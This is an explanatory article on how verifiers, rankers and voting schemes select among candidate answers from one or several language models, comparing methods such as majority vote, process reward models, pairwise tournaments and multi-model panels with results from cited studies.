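# Verifiers and rankers that select among answers from several AI models

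## What does it mean to select among answers from several models?

A language model can write a different answer each time it attempts the same problem, because the software that runs it picks each word partly at random. Many AI systems make use of this by collecting attempts from one or more models and returning one as the answer. Verifiers and rankers are the parts of these systems that choose which attempt to return. A verifier judges whether an attempt is correct, and a ranker orders attempts by comparing them with one another.

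Choosing can be hard even when a right answer is there to be chosen. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, attempt 128 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, 10,000 times each. On 98% of the problems at least one attempt ended in the right answer. Returning the most common answer solves only about 43% of them, according to Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, who worked from the same published attempts. (Brown and colleagues' own selection methods did slightly worse, reaching about 41%. The mismatch may be bookkeeping, since the result depends on whether 1/2 and 0.5 count as one answer or two.)

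### From problem to returned answer

Given a problem, one or more models, called generators, each write some candidates. A candidate is a complete attempt, with its reasoning and final answer. Several candidates can share an answer, so sixteen candidates may contain only three or four distinct answers. A selector picks one candidate from the full set, called the candidate pool, and the system returns that candidate's answer.

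In the MATH experiment, a single generator produced all the candidate answers. The selector's task is the same when models from other companies also produce candidates.

The simplest selector is a majority vote, which returns the most frequent final answer and ignores the reasoning behind it. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes self-consistency, in which all the votes come from one model, and an answer is considered more believable if many different lines of reasoning lead to it. Voting needs answers that can match, so for free-form text the review describes a variant in which a language model picks the candidate most consistent with the rest. In best-of-N selection, a verifier instead scores each of N candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

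Two quantities describe how well all this goes. Coverage is the chance that the pool contains at least one correct candidate, which is also the accuracy that a perfect selector would reach. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the answer actually selected. For Llama on MATH the gap is 98 minus 43, or 55 percentage points. Iyengar writes the relation as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

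On MATH, the model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of problems, and the vote selected a correct answer for about 44% of those, giving an overall accuracy of 43%.

The first factor, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^N if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. Using the average success rate across problems as p can greatly overestimate coverage. Llama solves an average MATH problem on 27% of attempts, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

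The second factor is where voting gets stuck. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, replayed the published Llama attempts in batches of different sizes:

| Candidates per problem | Coverage | Majority vote | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66.4% | 38.8% | 27.6 points |
| 64 | 78.8% | 42.0% | 36.8 points |
| 256 | 87.0% | 43.1% | 43.9 points |
| 1,024 | 91.6% | 43.2% | 48.4 points |

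Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 12 on 30% of its attempts at a problem and the right answer 15 on 10%, with the rest scattered. With ten attempts, either answer might win the vote. Ten thousand attempts will produce roughly 3,000 votes for 12 and 1,000 for 15, so the problem counts as covered because some attempts are right, but the vote is reliably wrong. More sampling only makes the vote a better estimate of the model's most likely answer. Li and Li checked this over all 10,000 attempts and found that Llama's most common answer was correct on 43.0% of the problems, which is almost exactly where the vote's accuracy levels off.

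The gap between majority vote and coverage can be much smaller for newer models than for Llama-3-8B. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) ran three newer open reasoning models on 150 contest questions, mostly from 2025 and 2026, with sixteen candidates per question. The vote was right 78.4% of the time and coverage was 87.7%, a gap of about 9 points. When the vote was wrong, the pool contained a correct answer in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%; the match with the Llama figure is a coincidence). A perfect selector would therefore have fixed perhaps half of these models' errors, and fixing the rest would have required better candidates.

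### Selecting, merging and comparing

In some systems, a model reads all the candidates and writes a new answer from them instead of selecting one. Coverage limits the accuracy of selection but not of this kind of merging. If every candidate is wrong, a selector can only return a wrong answer or nothing, but a merging model can still combine correct steps from different candidates.

In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed small models eight attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and asked for one reconciled answer. On about 1% of questions, the new answer was right although all eight attempts were wrong. Most of the benefit came from questions that some attempts had answered correctly. For the model Qwen 3 4B, the merged answer differed from the majority on 4.8% of questions and was right on 86.3% of those. Merging scored 0.85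 overall, compared with 0.81 for majority voting. To test whether the model was just solving the problem a ninth time, the researchers also gave it a single attempt to read. It then scored 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the attempt alone, which suggests that the gain comes from comparing attempts.

A merged answer is new text that somebody has to check from scratch, whereas a selected candidate comes with the reasoning that led to it. Merging can also drop content that only one candidate got right. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a system that sorts the candidates' claims, conflicts, calculations and sources into a saved document before writing the final answer. When exactly one candidate had met a grading criterion, the system's final answer also met it 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.7% when a model fused the answers directly.

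Microsoft's Model Council is a comparison mode in Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft Copilot. Researcher puts the same question to a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each alone contributes. A separate judge model evaluates the reports to create that summary, according to gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog. Model Council neither selects nor merges the reports. In the terms above, the user is the selector for a pool of two candidates, and can pick one report or combine the two.

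The same agent has a mode called Critique that is closer to merging. GPT writes a report and Claude makes a second pass to strengthen it, so the user sees one text, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. In gauravanand's post, Critique scored 7.0 points above the best earlier system on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. The post gives no accuracy figure for Council, so it's hard to know whether Council's summary helps people pick the better report. Council is an early-access feature, and its planned general release has slipped from July to December 2026, according to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365): Researcher Council* (2026).

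### Why a program can't always do the choosing

For some tasks a program can determine whether a candidate is correct, so a selector can run the program on every candidate and return one that passes. Three of the five tasks that Brown and colleagues studied can be checked this way. A proof checker for the language Lean verifies formal proofs step by step. Programming-contest problems come with test cases. SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, comes with each project's unit tests, which check whether the code behaves as the developers expect. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250.

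The 56% figure depends on using the same tests to pick the winning patch and to grade it. A developer with a new bug often doesn't have those tests yet. Tests can also be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky test suites, which can pass and fail the same patch on different runs. In the programming-contest data, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions the dataset lists as correct. Of the checks in the study, only the proof checker comes close to a guarantee, and it works only on mathematics already written in a formal language.

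MATH problems have definite answers but lack a check of this kind, because confirming an answer requires the answer key, which a system in use doesn't have. The 98% coverage figure is the score a selector with the answer key would get. Other tasks have no answer key at all. Jayalath and colleagues give clinical guidance, open-ended dialogue and creative writing as examples, where several answers can be valid and experts may disagree about which is best.

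When a task isn't checkable, the selector has to be a vote or a learned verifier, which is a model that judges candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists the main designs: models that score the final answer, models that score each step, and models that write their verdict as text.

Judging candidates by their reasoning might work better than choosing the most common answer. Brown and colleagues hand-graded 105 pieces of reasoning that had led Llama to correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that over 90% followed valid steps. This mostly held even on problems the model rarely got right, so a rare correct answer usually comes with decent reasoning that a verifier could detect. Yet the reward model they tried, a learned scorer that did well on a leaderboard for such models, levelled off after about 100 candidates, much as majority voting did.

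Li and Li tested selection by stopping sixteen-vote runs after twelve votes and asking language models to read the candidates and choose one. In 268 cases, the correct answer was in the pool but too far behind to win the vote. Small models judging their own pools picked it 34% of the time, compared with 15% when they solved the same problems from scratch. But in the 819 cases where the vote was already right, the same judges chose a wrong answer 29% of the time. Across all 2,000 cases, asking these judges worked about as well as collecting the last four votes, with a gain of only 0.05 points. A much larger judge, Qwen3.5-27B, gained 32.5 points on the same comparison, but it could also solve about 70% of the 268 stuck cases without seeing any candidates, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from selection.

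### What "trustworthy" could mean here

People who call such a system trustworthy may just mean that it is more accurate than a single attempt. Researchers can measure this directly with an answer key, but the choice of baseline matters. Ma and Zhang argue that a system combining a weak model with a strong one should have to beat the strong model working alone, not just the weak one.

Someone else may care more about being warned when an answer may be wrong. A system can be wrong fairly often and still be safe to rely on if it has a usable signal of when it may be wrong, and either passes those problems to a person or abstains, meaning it returns no answer. One of the selectors that Iyengar analyses abstains when its verifier accepts no candidate, and the formula counts that as a failure. This is reasonable when measuring accuracy but odd when measuring how well a system warns of errors,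 since a doctor would presumably prefer no answer to a confident wrong one. A settled vote doesn't provide this warning either. Li and Li call a vote locked once the remaining votes can't change the winner, and they note that a locked answer may be wrong. At 1,024 candidates per problem, Llama's votes on MATH were wrong more than half the time.

A third demand is that an outsider can see why the system chose one answer over the others. Majority voting partly meets this demand, since anyone can recount the votes, but an outsider can't tell from the count why the models favoured a wrong answer. A verifier's score can be even harder to interpret. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) plots one verifier's scores for 180 runs on computer tasks, all from tasks where some runs had succeeded and others had failed. Of the 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. A system that prefers an answer scored 0.52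 to one scored 0.49 may well be choosing correctly, but a reviewer can't tell from the two scores why it made that choice.

Jayalath and colleagues replace the single score with a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a health answer recommends seeing a professional. A reviewer can then see which criteria a candidate answer failed, but still has to trust the model that judges each criterion, which was GPT-4o in the paper's experiments.

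## How do verifiers and rankers pick a candidate?

A majority vote needs only the final answers. Every other selector combines a judge, which reads the candidates and gives them scores or preferences, with a rule that turns those judgments into one choice. Different rules can pick different winners from the same scores.

### Scoring a whole candidate

An outcome verifier reads a problem and one candidate, and outputs the probability that the candidate's final answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained such verifiers on GSM8K, which they created for the same paper. Their recipe has three steps:

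1. Train a language model on the 7,500 training problems for two passes. This model is the generator.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the answer key.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict the label of each of these roughly 750,000 solutions.

The generator was deliberately trained for only two passes. With more training, its single best guess kept improving, but its 100 guesses included the right answer less often.

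For a new problem, the system uses best-of-N selection, generating 100 candidates and returning the one the verifier scores highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. Most of the extra computation goes into generating the candidates, because the generator produces each one word by word, while a verifier can process a finished candidate in a single pass.

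The labels need no human graders, but they are crude, because a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. It's hard to know what a verifier learns from such labels. In one example that Cobbe and colleagues picked out, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right answer and a faulty explanation, so it had apparently learned something about reasoning. But a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues. With too few training problems, verification didn't help, probably because the verifier memorised the right answers.

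### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a candidate's reasoning, so it can mark where a solution goes wrong. To train one, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral, collecting about 800,000 labels across 75,000 model-written solutions. The researchers looked for solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current best reward model scored highly, because obvious mistakes would have taught the model little. They trained on the labels only up to the first mistake in each solution.

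The large process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, choosing among up to 1,860 candidates per problem. An outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting, although it had about ten times as much training data as the process reward model. The two training sets contained different solutions, so this isn't a clean comparison. The researchers therefore used the large process reward model to label data for smaller models, all trained on identical solutions. Models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on final-answer labels at every amount of data.

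The process reward model's advantage also held on recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Choosing among 100 candidates, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting. The outcome verifier did worse than majority voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, and beat it overall only because of its results on two mathematics competitions.

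Human labels are expensive, so later projects have tried to generate labels automatically. The usual method keeps a solution up to some step and has a model finish it several times. If any version reaches the right answer, the step counts as correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with asking a language model to judge each step and with using the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. It measures how often the trained model picked a right answer from eight candidates, and how well it found the first wrong step in a solution (as an F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions).

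| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Right answer picked from eight | Finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the solution eight times | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two rankings are opposite. Zhang and colleagues explain that finishing a solution measures whether the right answer is still within reach, and a good model can sometimes reach it from a wrong step. Picking a right answer also doesn't require sound reasoning, so a model that tolerates flawed steps can still do well in the first test. The differences in that test are only about a point, and none of the three models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The differences in finding errors are much larger, so the human labels are probably the better choice for somebody who wants to trust the reasoning as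 well as the answer.

A process reward model still has to reduce its step scores to one number per candidate. Suppose a candidate has three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30:

- the minimum is 0.30
- the product is 0.26
- the mean is 0.72.

A rival candidate whose three steps all score 0.70 has a minimum of 0.70, a product of 0.34 and a mean of 0.70. It ranks above the candidate with the bad step by minimum and by product, but below it by mean.

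Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the product of its step scores, which they define as the probability that every step is correct. This makes sense if each score is a probability, but it penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each come to only 0.60. Using the minimum instead scores a solution by its weakest step, whatever its length. With the mean, good steps can make up for a bad one, which seems wrong for a proof but may be reasonable when step scores are noisy. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the mean, with a scorer of only 0.6 billion parameters.

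A fourth option is to use only the last step's score, which assumes that this score already reflects everything before it. Under the labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good, so a candidate that makes a mistake and then corrects it could score well on its last step even though its minimum score would be low. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score to choose among 8 to 128 candidates.

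The rule for combining step scores sometimes depends on the type of score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the product to models that classify each step as right or wrong, and the minimum to models that output arbitrary real numbers, whose product could be meaningless. In practice the choice may not matter much. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step's score with the product of all step scores when choosing among eight candidates. Average accuracy differed by 1.0 point for a small Llama model, and by 0.1 points or less for a small Qwen model and a larger Llama.

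### From scores to an answer

Once every candidate has a score, the selector needs a rule for choosing between answers. Suppose that six candidates reach three different answers:

| Answer | Scores of its candidates | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Majority voting picks A, returning the top scorer picks B, and a score-weighted vote, which adds up the scores behind each answer, picks C.

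Majority voting assumes that the generators reach the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. It doesn't use the verifier's scores, so a bad verifier can't hurt it. Picking the top scorer assumes that the verifier is reliable and that agreement between candidates adds no information. If the verifier mistakenly gives one wrong candidate a high score, such as 0.9, that candidate can be selected over all the correct ones. This risk grows with the number of candidates, and Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall beyond 400 candidates.

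The score-weighted vote assumes that both agreement and scores carry information, and that adding scores is a sensible way to combine them. The second assumption is doubtful when scores bunch together, because a weighted vote then becomes little more than a majority vote. Suppose another verifier ranks the six candidates in the same order but gives scores only between 0.4 and 0.6. A's three candidates score 0.44 each, B's one candidate scores 0.58, and C's two score 0.54 and 0.52. B still has the top score, but the sums are 1.32 for A, 0.58 for B and 1.06 for C, so the weighted vote picks A. Scores do bunch in practice, as they did for the computer tasks in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*.

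Experiments on weighted voting disagree somewhat. *SCAN* (2025) scores each candidate by its weakest step, and found that adding up the scores of candidates with the same answer, then choosing the answer with the highest total, worked better than returning the highest-scoring candidate. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement from weighted voting with their process reward model, possibly because their verifier was already much better than unweighted voting, so the votes added little.

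Cobbe and colleagues let only the top-ranked candidates vote, a compromise between choosing the single top-ranked candidate and letting every candidate vote. With 100 candidates, letting the top three to five vote worked best. With 3,200, the best number was about 30. This rule uses only the order of the scores, so compressing them into a narrower range without reordering them wouldn't change the result.

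Scoring answers for a weighted vote can take very little compute. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) uses a two-layer network that reads the internal activations the generator already produces while writing. With 64 attempts per problem by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the weighted vote scored 71.7% on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), compared with 65.0% for a plain vote. The weighted vote also beat votes weighted by a separate 7-billion-parameter process reward model by up to 4.2 points. This method may not work for a mixed pool, because the scorer needs the generator's activations, which companies selling access to closed models don't normally provide.

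### Verifiers that write before they score

A generative verifier gives its verdict as text, which lets it use a language model's ordinary training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the verifier predicts a marker after each step that indicates either an error or no error. The probability of the no-error marker is the step's score, and the candidate's score is the product of its step scores.

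The model can also write a critique before giving its verdict. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, the prompt contains two candidates and instructions to analyse each carefully, then rate each from 1 to 20. The method needs no training, so the model relies on the prompt and what it already knows instead of the labelled solutions that Cobbe and colleagues used.

Asking for a rating in this way usually throws away information. Suppose a model is torn between ratings of 4 and 5, with probabilities of 55% and 45%. If it gives its most likely rating, the result is 4. A second candidate for which the model gives 4 a probability of 90% and 3 a probability of 10% also gets a 4, and the two are tied. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* instead averages over the probabilities, which gives 4.45 for the first candidate and 3.90 for the second:

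score = Σ P(rating g) × g, averaged over C criteria and K repeats

The criteria for software tasks are whether the candidate meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs show no signs of failure. The standard setting uses three criteria and repeats the evaluation eight times for each, which gives 24 evaluations per pair of candidates.

Averaging breaks ties between candidates, but it can also favor the wrong one. In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a database query without changing the result. One attempt compared its new query with the old one on the original database and succeeded. Another compared them on an altered copy and failed the hidden test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the pair 100 times. With ordinary ratings from 1 to 5, the successful attempt came out ahead 12 times and the other 88 were ties. With averaging over the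 20-level scale, there were no ties. The successful attempt came out ahead 77 times, but the failed one came out ahead 23 times, which had never happened with the ordinary ratings. Breaking the 88 ties with a coin would have given about 56 correct choices, so 77 is still an improvement.

Across a larger set of agent runs, ordinary ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons. A single averaged rating was about as accurate as the mean of 16 ordinary ones, so averaging can save a lot of computation. However, it requires a model that reveals its probabilities, and several leading models don't. In one workaround, GPT-5.5 wrote the critique, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supplied the probabilities. With one repeat, this picked the better attempt 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% with GPT-5.5's own ratings.

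The method's best-known results come from combining averaged ratings with a tournament. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks an agent carries out by typing commands, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of single attempts. With five attempts per task, the verifier raised this to 86.5%, compared with coverage of 92.1%. The verifier was again Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is much older and weaker than GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues checked by people, the pool contained one candidate each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The selected candidate was right on 78.2% of issues, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and coverage of 84.4%.

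The verifier therefore captured a little over a third of the possible gain on the first benchmark and a quarter on the second. The second result is smaller when measured against Ma and Zhang's baseline, the strongest model working alone. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8% of the issues, so selecting among three models added 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

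A verifier that scores one candidate at a time can give 0.9 to one answer and 0.7 to a different one, although at most one is right. A pairwise ranker takes two candidates together and outputs which is better, so it can compare them directly where they disagree. LLM-Blender, a 2023 system, used a trained pairwise ranker called PairRanker to choose among the outputs of different language models.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, get the comparisons from prompts alone. Their method works like a knockout competition in sport, and each match between two candidates goes as follows:

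1. Five prompts each ask a language model to compare the candidates on one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. The model can choose either candidate or express no preference.
2. Each prompt runs twice, with the candidates in opposite orders, because language models often favour a position. (GPT-5-mini picked the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions only about a third of the time.) If the two runs disagree, the method picks one of the candidates at random.
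3. The candidate that wins more aspects goes through to the next round, and a random choice breaks ties.

With eight candidates, three rounds produce a winner. Guan and Du tested the method on contest mathematics, difficult multiple-choice questions and two chess tasks, with three generators. It did best in 14 of 15 combinations. The table shows some results for GPT-5.2, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. In the table, AIME is a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

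| Selector, eight candidates | AIME | HMMT | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 52.7% |
| Approval by aspect, one candidate at a time | 78.0% | 36.6% | 62.0% |
| Knockout, asking five times which is better overall | 69.3% | 31.2% | 61.7% |
| Knockout by aspect | 82.7% | 39.8% | 70.0% |

Guan and Du conclude that comparing pairs and splitting the judgment into aspects both help. Splitting into aspects seems to matter more, since judging single candidates by aspect beat the general pairwise question on all five task sets for GPT-5.2 and on four of five for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the gains are uncertain. On HMMT, which has only 93 problems, the 3.2-point lead over single-candidate approval has a 95% interval from −1.1 to 8.6.

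People can also use the aspects to change what counts as better. Guan and Du added a sixth prompt that favoured concise solutions and gave it three votes. The selected AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and accuracy on the two mathematics contests never fell by more than three problems. Making the same change to a trained verifier would probably require new training data.

Pairwise comparison takes more compute than approving candidates one at a time. A knockout among eight candidates has seven matches, and judging each match on five aspects in both orders takes 70 model calls, each processing two candidates. Approving the eight candidates one at a time takes 40 calls, each processing one candidate. The knockout therefore processes 3.5 times as much candidate text, and its rounds have to run one after another.

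The cost would be much higher if every candidate met every other. N candidates form N(N−1)/2 pairs, while a knockout needs only N−1 matches because each match removes one candidate. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses an intermediate design. It first arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each with its neighbours, so that every candidate appears once in each position. The k candidates that do best become pivots, and all the others then play only against the pivots. This takes at most N + k(N−k) + k(k−1)/2 comparisons:

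| Candidates | Knockout | Three pivots | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 26 | 28 |
| 20 | 19 | 74 | 190 |
| 100 | 99 | 394 | 4,950 |

A knockout eliminates a candidate after one loss, so it depends on each comparison being reliable. In Guan and Du's experiments, a correct candidate beat an incorrect one in 78% to 92% of matches, depending on the task and generator. For GPT-5.2's chess moves, it won 87.9%. At that rate, if only one of eight candidates is correct, it would win the three matches it needs about 68% of the time, assuming the matches are independent. Pools with several correct candidates are safer because if one loses, another can still win.

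Guan and Du also ran all 28 comparisons for each chess problem and picked the candidate with the most wins. This raised accuracy from the knockout's 70.0% to 75.7%, with coverage at 80.0%. They take this as evidence that a knockout captures most of the available signal, but running four times as many comparisons also closed more than half of the gap between the knockout's accuracy and coverage.

Pivots offer a better tradeoff between accuracy and number of comparisons when the pool is large. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* tested them on Terminal-Bench tasks with 20 candidates each, where single attempts succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs raised the success rate to 67.4%. A single pivot reached 65.8% with about a fifth of the comparisons, and nine pivots reached 67.1% with about three quarters.

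The pivot design also weakens the effect of any one comparison. Instead of recording a win or a loss, it converts the difference between two candidates' scores into a probability:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of i − score of j))

The scores here run from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible difference counts as only 0.73 of a win. A candidate can make up for one bad comparison in the others, whereas a knockout would eliminate it.

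### Checking parts of a candidate

Sometimes no judge can reliably assess a whole candidate, but a smaller claim inside it is easy to check. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions about medical images. Suppose nine of sixteen candidates call a scan a CT scan and seven call it an MRI. A single check of the scan type affects all sixteen, because it counts for one group and against the other.

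The method first breaks each candidate into claims and records whether the candidate asserts, denies or doesn't mention each claim. Every candidate starts with a score based on how common its answer is, so without any checks the method is a majority vote. The selector then has a limited budget for checks. Looking up a structured fact uses 1 unit, asking a model about one claim uses 4, and asking it about a whole candidate uses 8. At each step, the selector estimates how much each check would raise the best candidate's expected score, and runs the one with the largest estimated increase per unit.

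In theory, checking the claims that candidates share can take far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. Suppose 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, and only one candidate is entirely right. Six exact checks, one per claim, will find it. Checking whole candidates one by one takes 60 checks to have more than a 95% chance of success. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, real candidates don't cover every combination. Real checks also make mistakes.

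The practical gains were small. With 16 candidates and a budget of 16 units, the method beat majority voting by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points on four sets of questions, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero on only two. The method was clearly better than checking claims at random on only one of the four sets.

The quality of the checks seems to explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues give each type of check an index of how well it separates right candidates from wrong ones, where 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all. The index was between 0.50 and 0.54 when a model checked single claims, and between 0.61 and 0.72 for checks of whole candidates. A check with an index of 0.54 moves a candidate's score from 0.50 to 0.54, which will rarely change the winner. So on these questions, checking single claims was less informative than checking whole candidates, the method it was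 meant to improve on.

The method logs each check, its result, its cost and the candidates it affected, so a reviewer can see which result changed the choice.

### Reasoning backwards from the answer

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) trains a model to take a problem and an answer and write the reasoning that connects them. To judge a candidate, the selector gives this inverse model the problem and the candidate's answer, then measures the probability the model assigns to the candidate's reasoning. The score is an average over the words, so long candidates aren't automatically worse. The score is high when the reasoning is what one would expect for a correct solution with that answer.

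The training data are the generator's own attempts, 32 per problem, sorted by whether the final answer was right. Training only on the correct attempts worked badly because the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, so Korman added a second objective that makes reasoning from correct attempts more probable than reasoning from incorrect ones by a fixed margin. The training signal is the same as in Cobbe and colleagues' method, but the score has a different meaning. Scoring takes one pass per candidate and doesn't require the true answer.

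Korman tested selection by an inverse model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Majority voting over 32 candidates picked a wrong one 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the inverse model. Both figures cover only problems with at least one right and one wrong candidate, so they measure selection, not overall accuracy. Part of the gain may come from selecting shorter reasoning, since picking the candidate with the shortest reasoning had an error rate of 13.1%.

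Countdown is also an unusually favourable test because the answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the reasoning behind it. A few lines of code can check whether an expression reaches the target, so the puzzle doesn't need a learned verifier. On GSM8K, where the answer is a single number, the inverse model picked correctly 76.5% of the time and the vote 75.4%, a difference Korman attributes to noise.

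The two methods differ more than the GSM8K average shows when questions are split by how many candidates were right. When fewer than half were right, the inverse model picked a right one 38.3% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the vote. When most were right, the inverse model picked a right one 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the vote. A system would ideally use the inverse model in the first case and the vote in the second, but it can't tell which case it is in without an answer key.

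A verifier that scores candidates one at a time can stop early by accepting the first one whose score passes a threshold, whereas voting requires several candidates. On Countdown, the inverse model reached 96.2% after an average of about four candidates, close to the 96.9% it reached with all 32.

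## What is gained when the candidates come from different models?

If a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one, taking more attempts from it won't fix the vote, but adding attempts from other models can if their most common wrong answers are different. In the earlier problem, a model answers 12 on 30% of its attempts and the correct 15 on only 10%. Suppose a second model answers 18 on 30% of its attempts and 15 on 20%, and a third answers 20 on 30% and 15 on 20%, with the rest of each model's answers scattered. Each model voting alone would get the problem wrong. In a pool with equal numbers of attempts from all three, 15 gets about 17% of the votes and each of the common wrong answers gets only 10%.

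Choosing among answers from different models can still fail. The models may all fail on the same problems, leaving no correct answer to select, or they may make the same mistake, which then wins the vote.

### Choosing by solving the problem again

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used other models to choose among candidates rather than to write them. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidates for each problem. Three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates. A candidate scored one point for each of the three models that reached the same answer, and ties went to the answer that was more common among the 12 candidates.

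In the table, OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with up to ten options each.

| Benchmark | Problems | Vote among the 12 | Panel's choice | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
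| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

On AIME 2024, the panel picked a right answer every time the pool contained one. The 20-point gain there is six problems. The gain on GPQA is five problems out of 198, which isn't statistically significant. The OlympiadBench result is probably the most reliable of the large gains because it is based on many more problems.

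A trained verifier did about as well as the panel in mathematics but worse in science. AceMath-72B, an outcome reward model for mathematics, matched the panel's 56.7% on AIME 2024 and came within a point of it on MATH-500. On GPQA, a science benchmark, it scored 30.3%, below the plain vote.

It's less clear that the panel was selecting, in the sense of recognising good candidates. Its members never read the candidates, so the gain could come simply from having better solvers than Qwen. The members' own accuracy suggests that much of it did. When Qwen and the three panel models each answered once and the most common answer won, they got 70.0% on AIME 2024, well above the 56.7% that any selector could reach from Qwen's pool. DeepSeek working alone, with a vote over 12 of its own attempts, got 63.3%. On AIME 2025 it got 53.3%, which beat not only the panel's choice but also the 43.3% that the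 four models reached by voting together. Someone with access to these models would have done better on AIME to ignore Qwen's candidates. (Separating selecting from solving properly takes a different test, which the next section describes.)

Liu's second experiment is a better argument for mixing models. It compares panels of two to four different models with panels of the same size made by sampling one model repeatedly. The repeated-sampling result is an average over the four models, so the two kinds of panel have the same average member accuracy. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, they ranged from 0.8 points less accurate to 3.6 points more accurate.

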